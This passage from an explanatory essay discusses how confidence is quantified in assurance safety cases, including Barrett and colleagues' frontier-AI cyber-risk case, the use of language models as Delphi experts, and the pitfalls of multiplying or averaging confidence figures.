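Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The safety case's main claim was that releasing a model would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The part they studied had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the result, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in judgements about future events. By the same calculation, an argument with 132 pieces of evidence would need about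 99.96% confidence in each.

Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in individual claims by having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates. They favor this approach partly because other people can repeat it. However, Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable and would measure nothing.

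Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put a credible number on confidence, but they think trying can improve a safety case. They also suggest looking at arguments that back the same claim with several different lines of support. Such arguments can reach high confidence with weaker components, provided the lines of support do not share a flaw.

### The same problems as maturity levels?

Engineers can add and multiply probabilities, unlike maturity levels, because the step from 0.7 to 0.8 is the same size as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. This advantage disappears if the inputs are ordered levels that someone has numbered. Certus's FUSE rule scores the levels from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain" and averages them. One piece of evidence rated "certain" and another rated "zero" therefore average to "medium", a result that depends on the levels being equally spaced, just as an average maturity level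 does. Engineers who use Certus can take the lowest level instead, and they can at least read the rule to see what it does.

Comparing two safety cases remains difficult. Suppose two teams with the same detector each list three claims at 95% confidence and multiply those figures to get 86%. One team then finds three more claims that its argument depends on, also at 95%. Its result drops to 74%, although the detector has not changed and the argument is now more complete. A carmaker that chose the safety case with the higher number would reward the less thorough team. If the teams averaged the figures instead, a team could raise its number by adding easy claims.

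As with maturity levels, the result may also depend on who does the assessment. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar numbers from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar numbers, and whether systems with higher numbers have fewer accidents. In 2025, Diemert and Weber still listed the lack of evidence that such methods give trustworthy results as one reason for the methods' limited use.

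The numbers are more useful for deciding what to do next within one argument. For the three claims about the photographs, the engineers could check the log and cut the chance that it is unreliable from 4% to 1%, which would raise their confidence from 93% to about 96%. Removing all the other doubts about one of the three claims would raise it only to 94%. They should check the log first, and they would make the same choice if the chance that it is unreliable were really 3% or 6%.
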